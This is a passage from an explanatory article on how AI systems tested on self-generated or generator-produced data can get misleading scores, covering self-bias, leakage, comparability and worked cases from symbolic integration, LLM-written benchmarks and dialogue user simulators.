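# AI systems that generate their own training and test data: what their scores can and cannot show

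## What it means for a system to write its own test

AI developers test their systems on sets of questions with known answers, which gives a score such as the percentage answered correctly. Traditionally, people write the questions. Some tests instead use questions generated by the system being tested, or by software that its builders wrote and also used to train it, and scores from these tests are easy to misread.

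Suppose two systems solve calculus problems, and each is tested on questions it wrote itself. System A's reported score is 90% and System B's is 80%. System A may be better at calculus, but it may also have written easier questions, or questions that closely resemble the problems it practised on, in which case part of its score comes from memory. The two percentages alone are not enough to determine how much of the ten-point gap is due to the systems and how much to the tests.

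### Training sets, test sets and scores

A machine learning system learns from a *training set* of examples and is scored on a *test set*, a separate collection that its builders hold back. They keep the two apart because a system can do well on examples it has already seen just by remembering them. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as a simple trick in which builders may do whatever they like with the training set, and systems are ranked by their scores on the test set. A *benchmark* is a test that many builders use for this purpose. Strictly, a *shared benchmark* is one fixed set of questions that every system answers, with all answers marked in the same way.

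An *item is* one question with its answer. The *answer key* is the set of answers that a person or program uses to mark the system's responses. The *generator* is whatever produces the items. It may be an ordinary program that fills in random numbers or a language model, an AI system that has learned to write text from large amounts of it. A *self-generated test* is a test whose items come from the system being evaluated or from its builders' own generator.

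Scores have *comparability*, a term from educational testing, when a difference between them reflects a difference between the systems and not between their tests. Schools meet this problem whenever they set two versions of an exam. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US professional body, treats two versions as interchangeable only if they measure the same things in the same ways, follow the same content and statistical specifications, and run under the same conditions with the same directions. Nobody has checked any of this in the calculus case. The glossary also treats comparability as a matter of degree, which depends on how someone has linked the two sets of scores statistically. A's and B's scores may therefore become partly comparable, but only after someone links them.

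*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports a claim made from it, such as "this system can integrate functions". The chapter *Validity*, by Truong and Koyejo, in the Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook *AI Measurement Science*, uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions in particular. People take the score as a sign of strong reasoning, so they assume it extends to differently worded questions, other formats and real use. A longer test does not support that assumption, because it only measures more precisely how the model does on questions of the same kind.

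The chapter then describes a hypothetical coding test with very stable scores, whose items came from a popular tutorial site. If the top models turn out to be the ones that had the site in their training data, the test measures memory for particular solutions, and the scores don't show that these models can code. The scores are still comparable, because every model took identical items. Conversely, model A's score of 90% might be decent evidence about A but useless for ranking A above model B.

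### Three situations

In the simplest case, one program generates both the training problems and the test problems. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a neural network to integrate functions. Differentiating is easier than integrating, so one of their programs worked backwards. It picked a random function, say x² sin x, and differentiated it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. The derivative became the question and the original function the answer. The program made 40 million training pairs this way and another 5,000 problems for the test. The network solved 98.4% of the test problems when it gave one answer to each.

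There is little doubt about the answer key here, because Lample and Charton could mark a response by differentiating it and comparing the result with the question, so a correct answer in an unexpected form still counted. The test's validity is harder to establish. Their backward program almost never produces the integral of x³ sin x as a question, even though the function is simple, because the answer is a long expression that the program seldom generates at random. A near-perfect score on this program's output therefore doesn't show how well the network does on a whole class of ordinary textbook problems.

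Program-made tests have since spread beyond calculus. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and other subjects, each with a program that checks the answers. The library is meant for both training and evaluation. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to spell words backwards and then tested it on 500 held-out examples of the same task. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) generates training problems in planning, logic and grammar and uses an external solver to verify each one. A team that both trained and tested a model on problems from that suite would be in the same position as Lample and Charton.

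In the second situation a language model writes the questions, and sometimes the answer key as well. In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote both, for mathematics and for language understanding. Each model first listed attributes that a question could have, such as its topic, and possible values for each, such as sports. It then drew a combination of values and wrote a question to fit, with an answer. No procedure like differentiation guarantees that these answers are correct. If a model puts a wrong answer in the key and later gives the same answer on the test, that answer is marked correct.

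In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also had the model grade the test. They tested translation, where a fixed answer key is of limited use because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4) wrote 200 passages for each language pair, for example in Bemba, a language of Zambia, for translation into English. All three then translated the passages, and the model that had written them graded the results. In one case out of three, then, the same model wrote, took and graded the test. Xu and colleagues designed the experiment to study *self-bias*, the extra score that a system gets on a test it wrote or grades, beyond what its ability would earn. Yuan and colleagues also set out to study self-bias, and both groups found it.

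In the last situation, the system has to supply part of its own test because the test measures its own behaviour. For example, to test whether a system can predict its own replies, the builders might ask it, "What would you say if a user asked you this?" The right answer differs between systems, so they have to check each system's prediction against its actual reply. Similarly, a test of whether a system can recognise mistakes in its own earlier work has to use that system's mistakes. The builders can use the same prompts and marking rules for two systems, but each system needs its own answer key.

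### Why people do it

The most obvious reason to have a model write test tasks is cost. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares its own model-generated work tasks with GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI built with people from the occupations concerned. The paper estimates that generating at least 50 tasks for each of 43 occupations cost under $1,000, while GDPval, with 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, would have cost at least $500,000. The GDPval figure is a rough calculation from wages and reviewing times. The paper reports only low-to-medium confidence in it, but considers it more likely too low than too high. It also says that GDPval may still be the better test because of the quality of its data.

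Other teams report similar savings. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, has about 6,000 items, and its automated pipeline refreshes them in an hour or two for about $30. Comparable work by hand takes one to two months and costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. A manual check of samples found that 96% of the answer keys were correct. For *FinInteract* (2026), a test built on ambiguous financial questions, each accepted item cost $0.31 in fees to model providers. Most of that was spent on passages the pipeline discarded, about nine for each item it kept. The figure excludes the wages of the people who spot-checked 10–20% of the accepted items. If these estimates were off by a factor of ten, the machine-made test would still be much cheaper.

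Tests also become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for *saturation*, the point at which the top models all score near the ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. It compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark with the noise expected from a test of that size. Nearly half of the benchmarks showed saturation, which was more common among older ones. A generator makes this easy to fix, because its owner can ask for longer words or bigger graphs whenever the old items become too easy.

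In the same study, the benchmarks that experts had curated held up better, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing worn-out tests with machine-written ones. Keeping test data private seemed to make little difference, but that result deserves less weight because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

A further reason is that a system may already have seen the test. Developers now train language models on huge collections of web pages, and Hardt points out that whoever later scores a model neither knows nor controls what those pages contained. A worse model may score higher because its training data included the test questions. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively worse on machine-written tests than on two well-known human-written ones, and they attributed this to those models having seen the human-written questions in training.

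Fresh questions reduce the risk of memorisation, but less than their makers sometimes suggest. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that their generators remove this worry because no two problems are identical, but problems that differ can still be nearly the same. A *near-duplicate* is a test item that differs from a training item only in details such as constants or names, so a system that remembers the steps for one can solve the other. Near-duplicates are one form of *leakage*, which is any information about the test items or their marking that reaches the system through its training data. A builder who draws both sets from one generator avoids leakage from the web but may create leakage between the two sets.

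Some subjects have too little existing data to collect. Xu and colleagues point out that in languages or fields where labelled data is scarce, a human-made test may not be feasible. Lample and Charton needed tens of millions of integrals with solutions, far more than any textbook holds. Yuan and colleagues add that companies now want tests tailored to their own uses, and that as models overtake people in a subject, it is getting harder to find people who can write difficult enough questions.

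### How common it is

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) covers 14,767 papers, first posted between January 2022 and August 2026, that introduced or substantially updated a test for language models or systems built on them. A language model read each paper in full and labelled where the test material came from and what did the scoring. The table compares the same eight months in each of three years.

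| January to August | Papers | Material from a generative model | Scoring by a language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,681 | 49.5% | 25.8% | 283 (16.8%) |
| 2025 | 3,282 | 53.1% | 35.5% | 764 (23.3%) |
| 2026 | 5,734 | 51.3% | 40.3% | 1,450 (25.3%) |

The share of papers that use models both to generate material and to score rose from about one in six to one in four. Nearly all of the increase came from scoring, since the share with model-generated material stayed around half throughout. If the two practices were independent, about 21% of the 2026 papers would combine them. The actual share was 1.22 times the expected share in 2026, down from 1.32 times in 2024, so the link between the practices is modest and has weakened slightly.

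The labels describe each paper as a whole and don't identify which model did what, so these figures don't count systems that write their own tests. A paper gets both labels even if one company's model writes the questions and another company's model marks the answers. If the labels are right, at most 25.3% of 2026 papers used one model for both jobs, and the true share could be far lower. The labels also don't record whether the model that wrote the questions was among the models that answered them. Of the 3,272 papers in the full collection with both labels, 77% also used human-written or real-world material.

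Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 randomly sampled papers belonged in the collection, but did not measure how often their labels were correct. A labeling error rate of 5% in each year could account for the small changes in model-generated material, but not for the rise in model scoring. Wang found that tests with material from programs or simulations grew from 25.0% of papers in 2024 to 32.7% in 2026, but did not record how many of those programs also supplied the training data.

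## Which comparisons a self-generated score can support

A score on a self-generated test depends on how good the system is, how hard the test is, and how much the system gains from having written it. The simplest way to combine these is a sum, in percentage points:

score = ability − difficulty + self-bias

A score depends on the system's ability, the test's difficulty and, only when a system takes its own test, self-bias. Self-bias includes everything that helps the system only on that test, such as near-duplicates, familiar wording or its own mistakes in the answer key. It can also lower the score, for example if the builders keep only the items that their own system got wrong.

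This model is rough. Percentages stop at 100, so a five-point lead means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. The Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty, handles that better. The sum also treats ability as one number that is the same on every test, which is often false. But a more realistic model has at least as many unknowns, so the same problem remains.

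### When each system takes only its own test

In the calculus example, System A scored 90 on its own test and System B scored 80 on its own. Subtracting one sum from the other gives:

90 − 80 = (A's ability − B's ability) + (difficulty of B's test − difficulty of A's test) + (A's self-bias − B's self-bias)

The left side is one known number, and the right side has three unknowns. If the tests are equally hard and there is no self-bias, A is 10 points better. But the scores would be the same if the systems were equally able and B's test were 10 points harder, or if B were 7 points better and its test were 17 points harder.

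Kolen (2025) gives a parallel example in a teaching module on comparing test scores. The average score on a 40-item exam rises from 27 one year to 30 in another, but the questions are different each year. Without more information, nobody can say whether the students got better or the exam got easier.

*Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026), a paper on exam statistics, describes the usual ways to compare two groups of students who took different tests. Examiners can assume that the groups are equally able, or give both some of the same questions, known as *anchor items*. Failing that, they can use background data on the students, on the strong assumption that it explains any difference in ability. None of these methods works for A and B as they stand. We can't assume they are equally able, because that is what the comparison is meant to find out. They also have no items in common,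 and two systems are far too few to work out how background facts such as size relate to scores.

### When the systems swap tests

Now suppose that each system also takes the other's test.

| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 70 |
| System B | 94 | 80 |

A scores higher on its own test than B does on its own, but B beats A on both tests. B leads by 4 points on A's test and by 10 on its own, an average of 7. A's test is also much easier. A scores 20 points higher on it than on B's test, and B scores 14 points higher, an average of 17. A's 10-point lead in the self-generated scores is therefore the 17 points it gained from the easier test minus the 7 it lost by being the weaker system.

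B's two leads differ because of self-bias. On A's test, A's self-bias shrinks B's lead, and on B's test, B's self-bias widens it:

4 = B's true lead − A's self-bias

10 = B's true lead + B's self-bias

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 6 as the sum of the two self-biases. Adding the two own-test scores and subtracting the other two gives the same figure (90 + 80 − 94 − 70 = 6), because each ability and each difficulty is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel.

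Averaging the two lines gives 7 = B's true lead + half of (B's self-bias − A's self-bias). The average lead of 7 is therefore B's true lead only if the two self-biases are equal. The four scores don't show whether they are. Each row of the next table reproduces all four scores exactly, with the difficulty of A's test set to zero. (Some zero point is necessary, because adding five points to every ability and every difficulty changes no score.)

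| A's self-bias | B's self-bias | A's ability | B's ability | Difficulty of B's test | B's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 90 | 94 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 87 | 94 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 84 | 94 | 14 | 10 |

If neither self-bias is negative, B's true lead is between 4 and 10 points, so B is the better system. Swapping tests doesn't always settle which system is better. If B had scored 88 on A's test, its true lead could be anywhere from −2 to 10 points.

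There are four scores and five unknowns, so one more number from an outside source would be enough to solve for them. For instance, if B led by 9 points on a test that neither system wrote, A's self-bias would be 5 points and B's would be 1. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about language models that grade answers. Its statistical model also has a separate term for self-bias, but it starts from a reference score, usually from human raters. Without one, a model that gives its own answers higher marks may simply have written better answers. In the paper's simulations with a fixed self-bias, the gap in marks understated that bias when the grader's own answers were worse than the others and overstated it when they were better.

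### Two real cases

Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, had four language models each write a test of 700 items. In most items, the solver has to find the sentence or phrase that doesn't belong in a passage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about half a point apart when they took the same test. On GPT-4o's test, GPT-4o scored 72.4% and Gemini scored 71.9%. On Gemini's test, GPT-4o scored 44.7% and Gemini scored 44.3%. Nearly all of the 28-point gap between the two models' scores on their own tests therefore comes from the difficulty of the tests.

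The additive model fails on the other two tests. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini wrote them, so the additive model predicts the same lead on both. But GPT-4o was 0.9 points ahead on the test by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini was 13.7 points ahead on the one by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With 700 items per test, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini has the higher average over all four tests, 58.9% to 56.0%, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher on three of them, so which is better depends on how much weight Llama's test deserves.

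*SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety, security and privacy tests, deals with a similar ambiguity. When a new test ranks models differently from an old one, the cause could be the models or the test. Its rule is to look at each kind of question separately. Disagreement confined to a few kinds suggests that the test is the cause, while disagreement spread evenly suggests that the models are. This rule doesn't settle much about Gemini's lead on Llama's test. The lead covers six of the seven kinds of item, which would suggest the models are the cause, but a generator's quirks could easily affect every kind of item too.

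The second case, from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, uses much newer systems. Three models each wrote 65 questions based on recent mathematics papers. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 82.3% on its own questions and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.5% on its own, a gap of 30.8 points. When both answered the same questions, Opus led by 10.0 points on its own set and 19.2 on Gemini's. The self-generated scores therefore ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the gap. Part of the remaining lead may come from the settings, since Gemini ran at medium reasoning effort after repeated failures at high effort.

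The two self-biases sum to −9.2 points here, which is well within the range that chance could produce with so few questions.

### What each claim requires

The safest claim a self-generated score can support is narrower than the ones people usually want to make. An example is "System A correctly answers about 90% of the items that this generator produces", which requires only a correct answer key and a large enough random sample of those items.

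To show that system A is better than system B, an evaluator has to give both the same items and mark them in the same way. Published comparisons often don't do this. Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models in *The novelty exposed* and found that 22 copied at least some rival scores from other reports, while only eight reran the rival models under one set-up. Using the same items also isn't enough if one of the systems wrote them. Xu and colleagues studied three models, and each came first on the translation test that it had written and graded itself. The comparison therefore also needs items from a neutral source, or a lead larger than any plausible self-bias.

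Showing that a system has improved since its last version requires a test that stays the same. Ho makes this point in a memo on US school testing. Even small revisions to a test can matter. Zwick (1992) describes an apparently steep fall in US reading scores between 1984 and 1986 that came partly from changes to the test, including changes in order.

If the new version of A also wrote a new test, the comparison fails for the same reason as the one between A and B. The score could even fall because the system got better. In the procedure that Yoa and colleagues used, a model makes each item harder until a copy of itself fails or the process reaches a limit, so a stronger model will tend to end up with a harder test. The builders can avoid this by giving both versions the old test. They then have to check that the old items didn't enter the new version's training data, and the old version may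 still have an advantage on items it wrote. Ho also points out that a measure that never changes drifts away from what students are currently learning. For AI systems, an unchanged test can also saturate.

The claim "A has mastered the task" doesn't compare A with another system, so it depends on whether the test is valid. The items have to cover the task, and somebody other than the generator has to decide how hard they should be. In Yoa and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 94.3% on the first drafts of its own items and 72.4% on the final versions, so it would have looked close to perfect if they had stopped at the first drafts.

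A low score can mislead too. MathArena's team at first allowed each model 20 uses of programming tools per problem on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming puzzles. When they raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Every model had the same limit at first, but that limit meant the test partly measured whether models could finish within 20 uses.

Self-generated tests are most useful for claims that a method helps. Suppose a team trains two networks on Lample and Charton's calculus problems, one with a new training method and one without, and tests both on the same held-out problems. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the difficulty of the test. It also cancels any advantage from training on the same generator's output, if that advantage is equal for both networks. The advantage may be unequal, because the new method might work mainly by helping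 the network learn that generator's quirks. The team can claim that the method helps on problems from this generator, but not that it helps with integration in general.

Such comparisons are less common than the claims that need them. Türkoğlu used language models to count claims of a new architecture or training method. Of the 73 claims counted, only 19 came with a test that added or removed the new part while keeping model size and training data the same. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison. No human has checked the count, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

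The team also has to train each version several times, because training involves chance. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a method with itself, changing only the random numbers used in training. On seven language tasks, between 11% and 34% of the pairs of trained models differed "significantly" in a test that should give false alarms at most 5% of the time. The test was working correctly, but it compares two trained models, and people read the result as a comparison of the methods used to train them.

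Marking errors also have to be equal on both sides of a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked models about invented films, cities and scientists, and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer agreed with a separate AI rater on 92% of a balanced sample. Yet on 300 matched cases, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the AI rater's, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. The scorer's bias differed between the two prompts. As with A and B, the measured difference is off by the difference between the two biases, however small the average error is.

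### Why more items don't solve the problem

Builders often respond to doubts about a test by making it longer, which is easy with a generator. The usual 95% error bar for a score *p*, written as a fraction, is ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *N* is the number of items. For A's score of 90%, that is about 6 points either way with 100 items and 0.6 points with 10,000.

The error bar covers only random variation in which items the generator produced. Difficulty and self-bias come from the generator, so they are the same in every batch and don't average out. With 100 items per test, the 10-point gap between A's and B's own-test scores has a range of roughly 0 to 20 points. With 10,000 items, the range narrows to between 9 and 11 points, and A's lead looks almost certain even though B is the better system.

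Yoa and colleagues checked the effect of test length by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write sets of 350 to 7,000 items and testing GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on each set. Its accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that Gemini's items are consistent with one another. But in the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 42.7% on Gemini's test and 68.3% on GPT-4o's, and adding items from the same two generators would only make the estimate of that 26-point gap more precise.

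## Comparing the generators: difficulty, coverage and rank order

GPT-4o-mini's scores on the tests generated by Gemini and GPT-4o differ by 26 points. This gap comes from the generators, so interpreting it requires comparing them. They may differ in how hard their items are, which parts of the subject they cover, and how they rank the systems tested. Two generators can produce very different scores and still rank the same system first, or produce nearly equal scores while testing different skills.

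### How to compare two generators

The easiest check is to profile the items. The evaluator draws a few thousand from each generator and records their length, topic and form. For integrals, this could mean counting the symbols in each question and answer and noting which functions appear. A profile requires no AI system and can quickly show that two generators cover different parts of a subject, but not how much the difference affects scores.

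To compare the difficulty of two generators' items, the evaluator gives both sets to a fixed panel of outside systems that neither wrote the items nor trained on either generator's output. The settings and marking must be the same for both sets. The average difference between each system's two scores estimates the difference in difficulty. The evaluator can then compare the systems' rankings on the two sets using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

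Builders who also use the generators for training can run a more revealing check by training one copy of the same system on each generator's output and testing every copy on every generator's items. Only the training data differs between the copies, so a copy that does well on its own generator's items but badly on another's has learned something that holds only for its own generator. If training on generator A prepares a system for B's items, but training on B doesn't prepare it for A's, then A's items probably cover most of what B's cover, and more.

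### Three ways to produce an integral

Lample and Charton's 2019 work on integration is a good example because they wrote three programs that each produce functions together with their integrals. All three start from random expressions, which combine x and small whole numbers using arithmetic and 15 functions such as sine, logarithm and square root.

The *forward* program draws a random function and tries to integrate it with SymPy, a free computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly). If SymPy fails, the program discards the function. For example, it might draw x(2x + cos 2x), whose integral is 2x³/3 + (x sin 2x)/2 + (cos 2x)/4. As in this example, the method typically produces short questions with long answers.

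The *backward* program, described earlier, differentiates a random answer to get the question. Its questions tend to be longer than their answers. For example, the answer x² sin x gave the question 2x sin x + x² cos x. The program never has to discard functions that software can't integrate.

The *by-parts* program uses integration by parts, a textbook rule for products. It draws two random functions, F and G, and differentiates them to get f and g. The rule is:

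∫ F g = F G − ∫ f G

If the program's collection already includes the integral of f G, the program can work out the integral of F g. Suppose F is x and G is sin x. Then f is 1, g is cos x, and f G is sin x, whose integral is −cos x. The program can add x cos x to its collection, with the answer x sin x + cos x. Each new result makes others possible, so the program can eventually add functions like x¹⁰ sin x. This fills part of the gap in the backward program's coverage.

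The lengths below are averages, in symbols.

| Generator | Training pairs | Question length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Even this simple profile shows that forward and backward items are very different. Forward answers are more than twice as long as their questions, while backward answers are less than a third the length of theirs.

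### What happened when the networks swapped tests

Lample and Charton trained the same kind of network on different combinations of this data and tested each version on held-out problems from every generator. In the results below, a problem counts as solved if any of the network's 50 candidate answers was correct.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
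| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The first two networks each failed on most of the other's problems, although their self-generated scores of 96.2% and 99.7%, seen alone, would make both seem able to integrate almost anything. By the calculation from the two-system example, their self-biases sum to 96.2 + 99.7 − 17.2 − 27.5 = 151.2 points, or about 76 points each on average.

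Neither network can have got these scores by memorising every possible problem. Lample and Charton estimate that there are about 10³⁴ possible expressions, and the largest training set had 40 million pairs. The networks did learn general patterns, but many of the patterns were properties of the generator and not of integration. (Near-duplicates, the subject of the next section, may also have raised the self-generated scores.)

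Lample and Charton explain the failures mainly by length. A network trained on backward data learns that integrating an expression tends to shorten it, which is wrong for forward problems. A network trained on forward data learns that integrating an expression tends to lengthen it. The by-parts results fit this account. By-parts questions are about as short as forward ones, and the forward-trained network solved 88.9% of them. The backward-trained network, which was trained on much longer questions, solved 59.2%.

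Length is probably not the whole explanation. Adding by-parts data gave the backward-trained network many short questions to train on, but its score on the forward test rose only from 27.5% to 56.1%. Forward answers are still nearly twice as long as by-parts answers, so length could account for some of the remaining failures. But the generators also produce functions of different forms, and Lample and Charton didn't vary length and form separately.

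The forward test has another limitation, because it contains only functions that SymPy can integrate. SymPy solved only 30% of the backward test, so the forward program would have discarded most functions of that kind. The forward-trained network did sometimes go further than SymPy. It correctly integrated x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1, for example, which SymPy couldn't do. (The answer is x² tan x + x.)

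### Did the network beat the mathematical software?

The best-known result of the 2019 work is a comparison with commercial software. On 500 problems from the backward test, the network solved 98.4% when allowed one answer per problem. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4%, and Matlab 65.2%. Lample and Charton concluded that their network significantly outperformed these systems.

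Every system answered the same problems, but the problems came from the generator that had also supplied the network's training data, which gave the network an advantage over the software. Time limits explain little of the gap, since Mathematica solved only 84.6% even with three minutes per problem.

Lample and Charton left the forward test out of this comparison because a computer algebra system had produced its answers and the result would have been uninteresting. Including it would have been unfair to the network, but it shows how much the choice of generator matters. SymPy would score about 100% on the forward test, since the generator discards every problem SymPy can't solve, while the backward-trained network scored 27.5%. On the backward test, the network scored 99.7% and SymPy 30%. Because the ranking reverses, neither test can show which is better at integration in general.

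Training on all three kinds of data largely solved the problem on these tests, with scores of 94.3% or more on each. But that only shows that the network could handle integrals from the three generators it was trained on. It could still fail on integrals that none of them tends to produce.

### Generators with wider coverage

Later researchers tried to find and fill those gaps. In *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) built a generator from the Risch algorithm, which determines whether a function has an integral made of ordinary functions. Their program chooses a denominator, then follows the algorithm's steps to find which numerators give the function such an integral.

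Suppose the denominator is log x + 1 and the numerator is an unknown ratio of polynomials, a(x). The algorithm shows that the fraction has an ordinary integral only if a(x) is a constant divided by x. The program might pick 2, which gives the question 2/(x(log x + 1)) and the answer 2 log(log x + 1). The program never has to discard an item, and it can control the expression's length by choosing some parts freely.

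Barket and colleagues then profiled 10,000 items from each generator. They counted a question and answer as close in length if they differed by fewer than 10 symbols. The lengths were close in 86% of Risch items, 65% of by-parts items, 29% of forward items and 9% of backward items. However, the new Risch generator left out square roots and other radicals, and had trouble with complicated denominators.

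Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, identified a gap in the backward method that counting symbols would not reveal. Differentiating 1/log x + 1/log² x gives −1/(x log² x) − 2/(x log³ x), and both fractions have log x to at least the second power in the denominator. To get the simpler fraction 1/(x log x), the original expression would have to contain log(log x), which random expressions rarely do. A network trained on backward data will therefore rarely see this kind of fraction.

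They solved this by adding suitable logarithms to the answer and then differentiating it. The resulting questions and answers are closer in length than those from backward generation, although the questions still tend to be longer. None of the generators is likely to produce an easy problem disguised as a hard one. For example, the integral of sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) is x, because the function always equals 1 despite its complicated form.

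Neither paper reports training a network on the new data, so they show that the items are more varied but not how much this helps. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, trained models for a related task: choosing which of Maple's 13 integration methods gives the shortest answer. The methods can give correct answers of very different lengths. The training data came from six generators: the three from 2019, the two newer ones and one based on substitution, another textbook rule.

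The models chose the best method for nearly 90% of 70,000 held-out items. Barket and colleagues also tested them on Maple's internal test suite, which none of the six generators had produced. Maple's developers built part of it from users' requests and bug reports, so it is closer to what people want to integrate. The best model still chose better than Maple's existing procedure. An earlier model had lost so much accuracy on outside data that the team did not claim it was better overall. Combining generators can widen coverage, but checking whether the coverage is wide enough for real use requires a test that none of them produced.

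### Dialogue systems and simulated users

The same problem arises when the generator is a simulated user. Developers of booking assistants and similar dialogue systems often train them by trial and error, which takes thousands of conversations. Real people are too slow and expensive, so a program plays the customer. It has a goal, such as booking a table for five at a moderately priced Italian restaurant, and the system gets a reward if the customer achieves it. The success rate that developers then report often comes from conversations with the same simulated user.

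In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated users for restaurant search. Three used hand-written rules to decide what to do next, and the other three learned how to decide from recorded conversations. To word their requests, some filled in templates, some retrieved sentences that real users had written, and some generated new sentences. One of the learned simulators handled decisions and wording together ("end to end").

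They trained one system with each simulator and then had every simulator talk to every system 200 times. They also recruited 100 people per system to try it. The table gives success rates in percent, with each system's score on its own simulator in bold. In the last row, a partly solved request counts as half a success.

| Tested with | Trained with rules, templates | Rules, retrieved | Rules, generated | Learned, templates | Learned, retrieved | Learned, end to end |
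|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | **97.5** | 96.0 | 79.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Rules, retrieved | 54.0 | **90.0** | 78.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Rules, generated | 72.5 | 97.5 | **95.0** | 35.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Learned, templates | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | **99.0** | 96.5 | 73.0 |
| Learned, retrieved | 92.5 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | **93.5** | 63.0 |
| Learned, end to end | 77.0 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 70.5 | **77.0** |
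| Average | 82.0 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 61.6 | 57.3 | 46.1 |
| Real people | 81.4 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 60.7 |

Scores on a system's own simulator were almost useless for predicting which systems would work best with people. The system with the highest such score, 99.0%, came fifth out of six with real users, and the system that came first had the second-lowest. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.09. Ranking the systems by their average score over all six simulators raises the correlation with the human results to 0.83, and leaving each system's own simulator out of its average gives the same order. Six systems are too few for precise correlations, but the difference is large.

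Systems trained with rule-based simulators succeeded at least 77% of the time when tested with learned ones, but systems trained with learned simulators succeeded at most 35.5% of the time with rule-based ones. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators rarely strayed from the main paths in the recorded conversations. The rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer, so systems trained with them got more practice with that request.

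Judging the simulators by reading their conversations would have been misleading. Ten volunteers gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall rating, 4.74, probably because its sentences were fluent and its conversations made sense. The rule-based simulator with generated wording got 3.36, the second-lowest rating, but the system trained with it solved 90.4% of real users' requests, compared with 78.1% for the system trained with the top-rated simulator.

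A later study, *ConvLab-3* (Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022), found a similar reversal. It trained systems with three simulators: ABUS, which follows rules, and TUS and GenTUS, which learn from data. GenTUS also writes its own sentences, while TUS only outputs abstract actions such as asking for a phone number.

| Trained with | Tested with ABUS | Tested with TUS | Tested with GenTUS | Average |
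|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 93% | 71% | 56% | 73.3% |
| TUS | 87% | 79% | 59% | 75.0% |
| GenTUS | 89% | 86% | 63% | 79.3% |

The three systems scored 93%, 79% and 63% on their own simulators, but their order reverses when scores are averaged across all three simulators. GenTUS is the hardest simulator for every system, so a system trained with it looks weak on its own simulator only because that test is harder. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the systems with real people in this comparison, so the average may not predict real performance as well as it did in the earlier study.

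In the 2019 study, the rule-based simulators generally produced the better systems, but here a learned simulator did. How a generator works therefore does not reliably predict its coverage.

### When a language model replaces human question writers

In the cases so far, the systems had trained on one of the generators. Evaluators also need to know what happens when a language model writes a test instead of people. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) studied this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* by recreating two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage, such as adding or comparing them.

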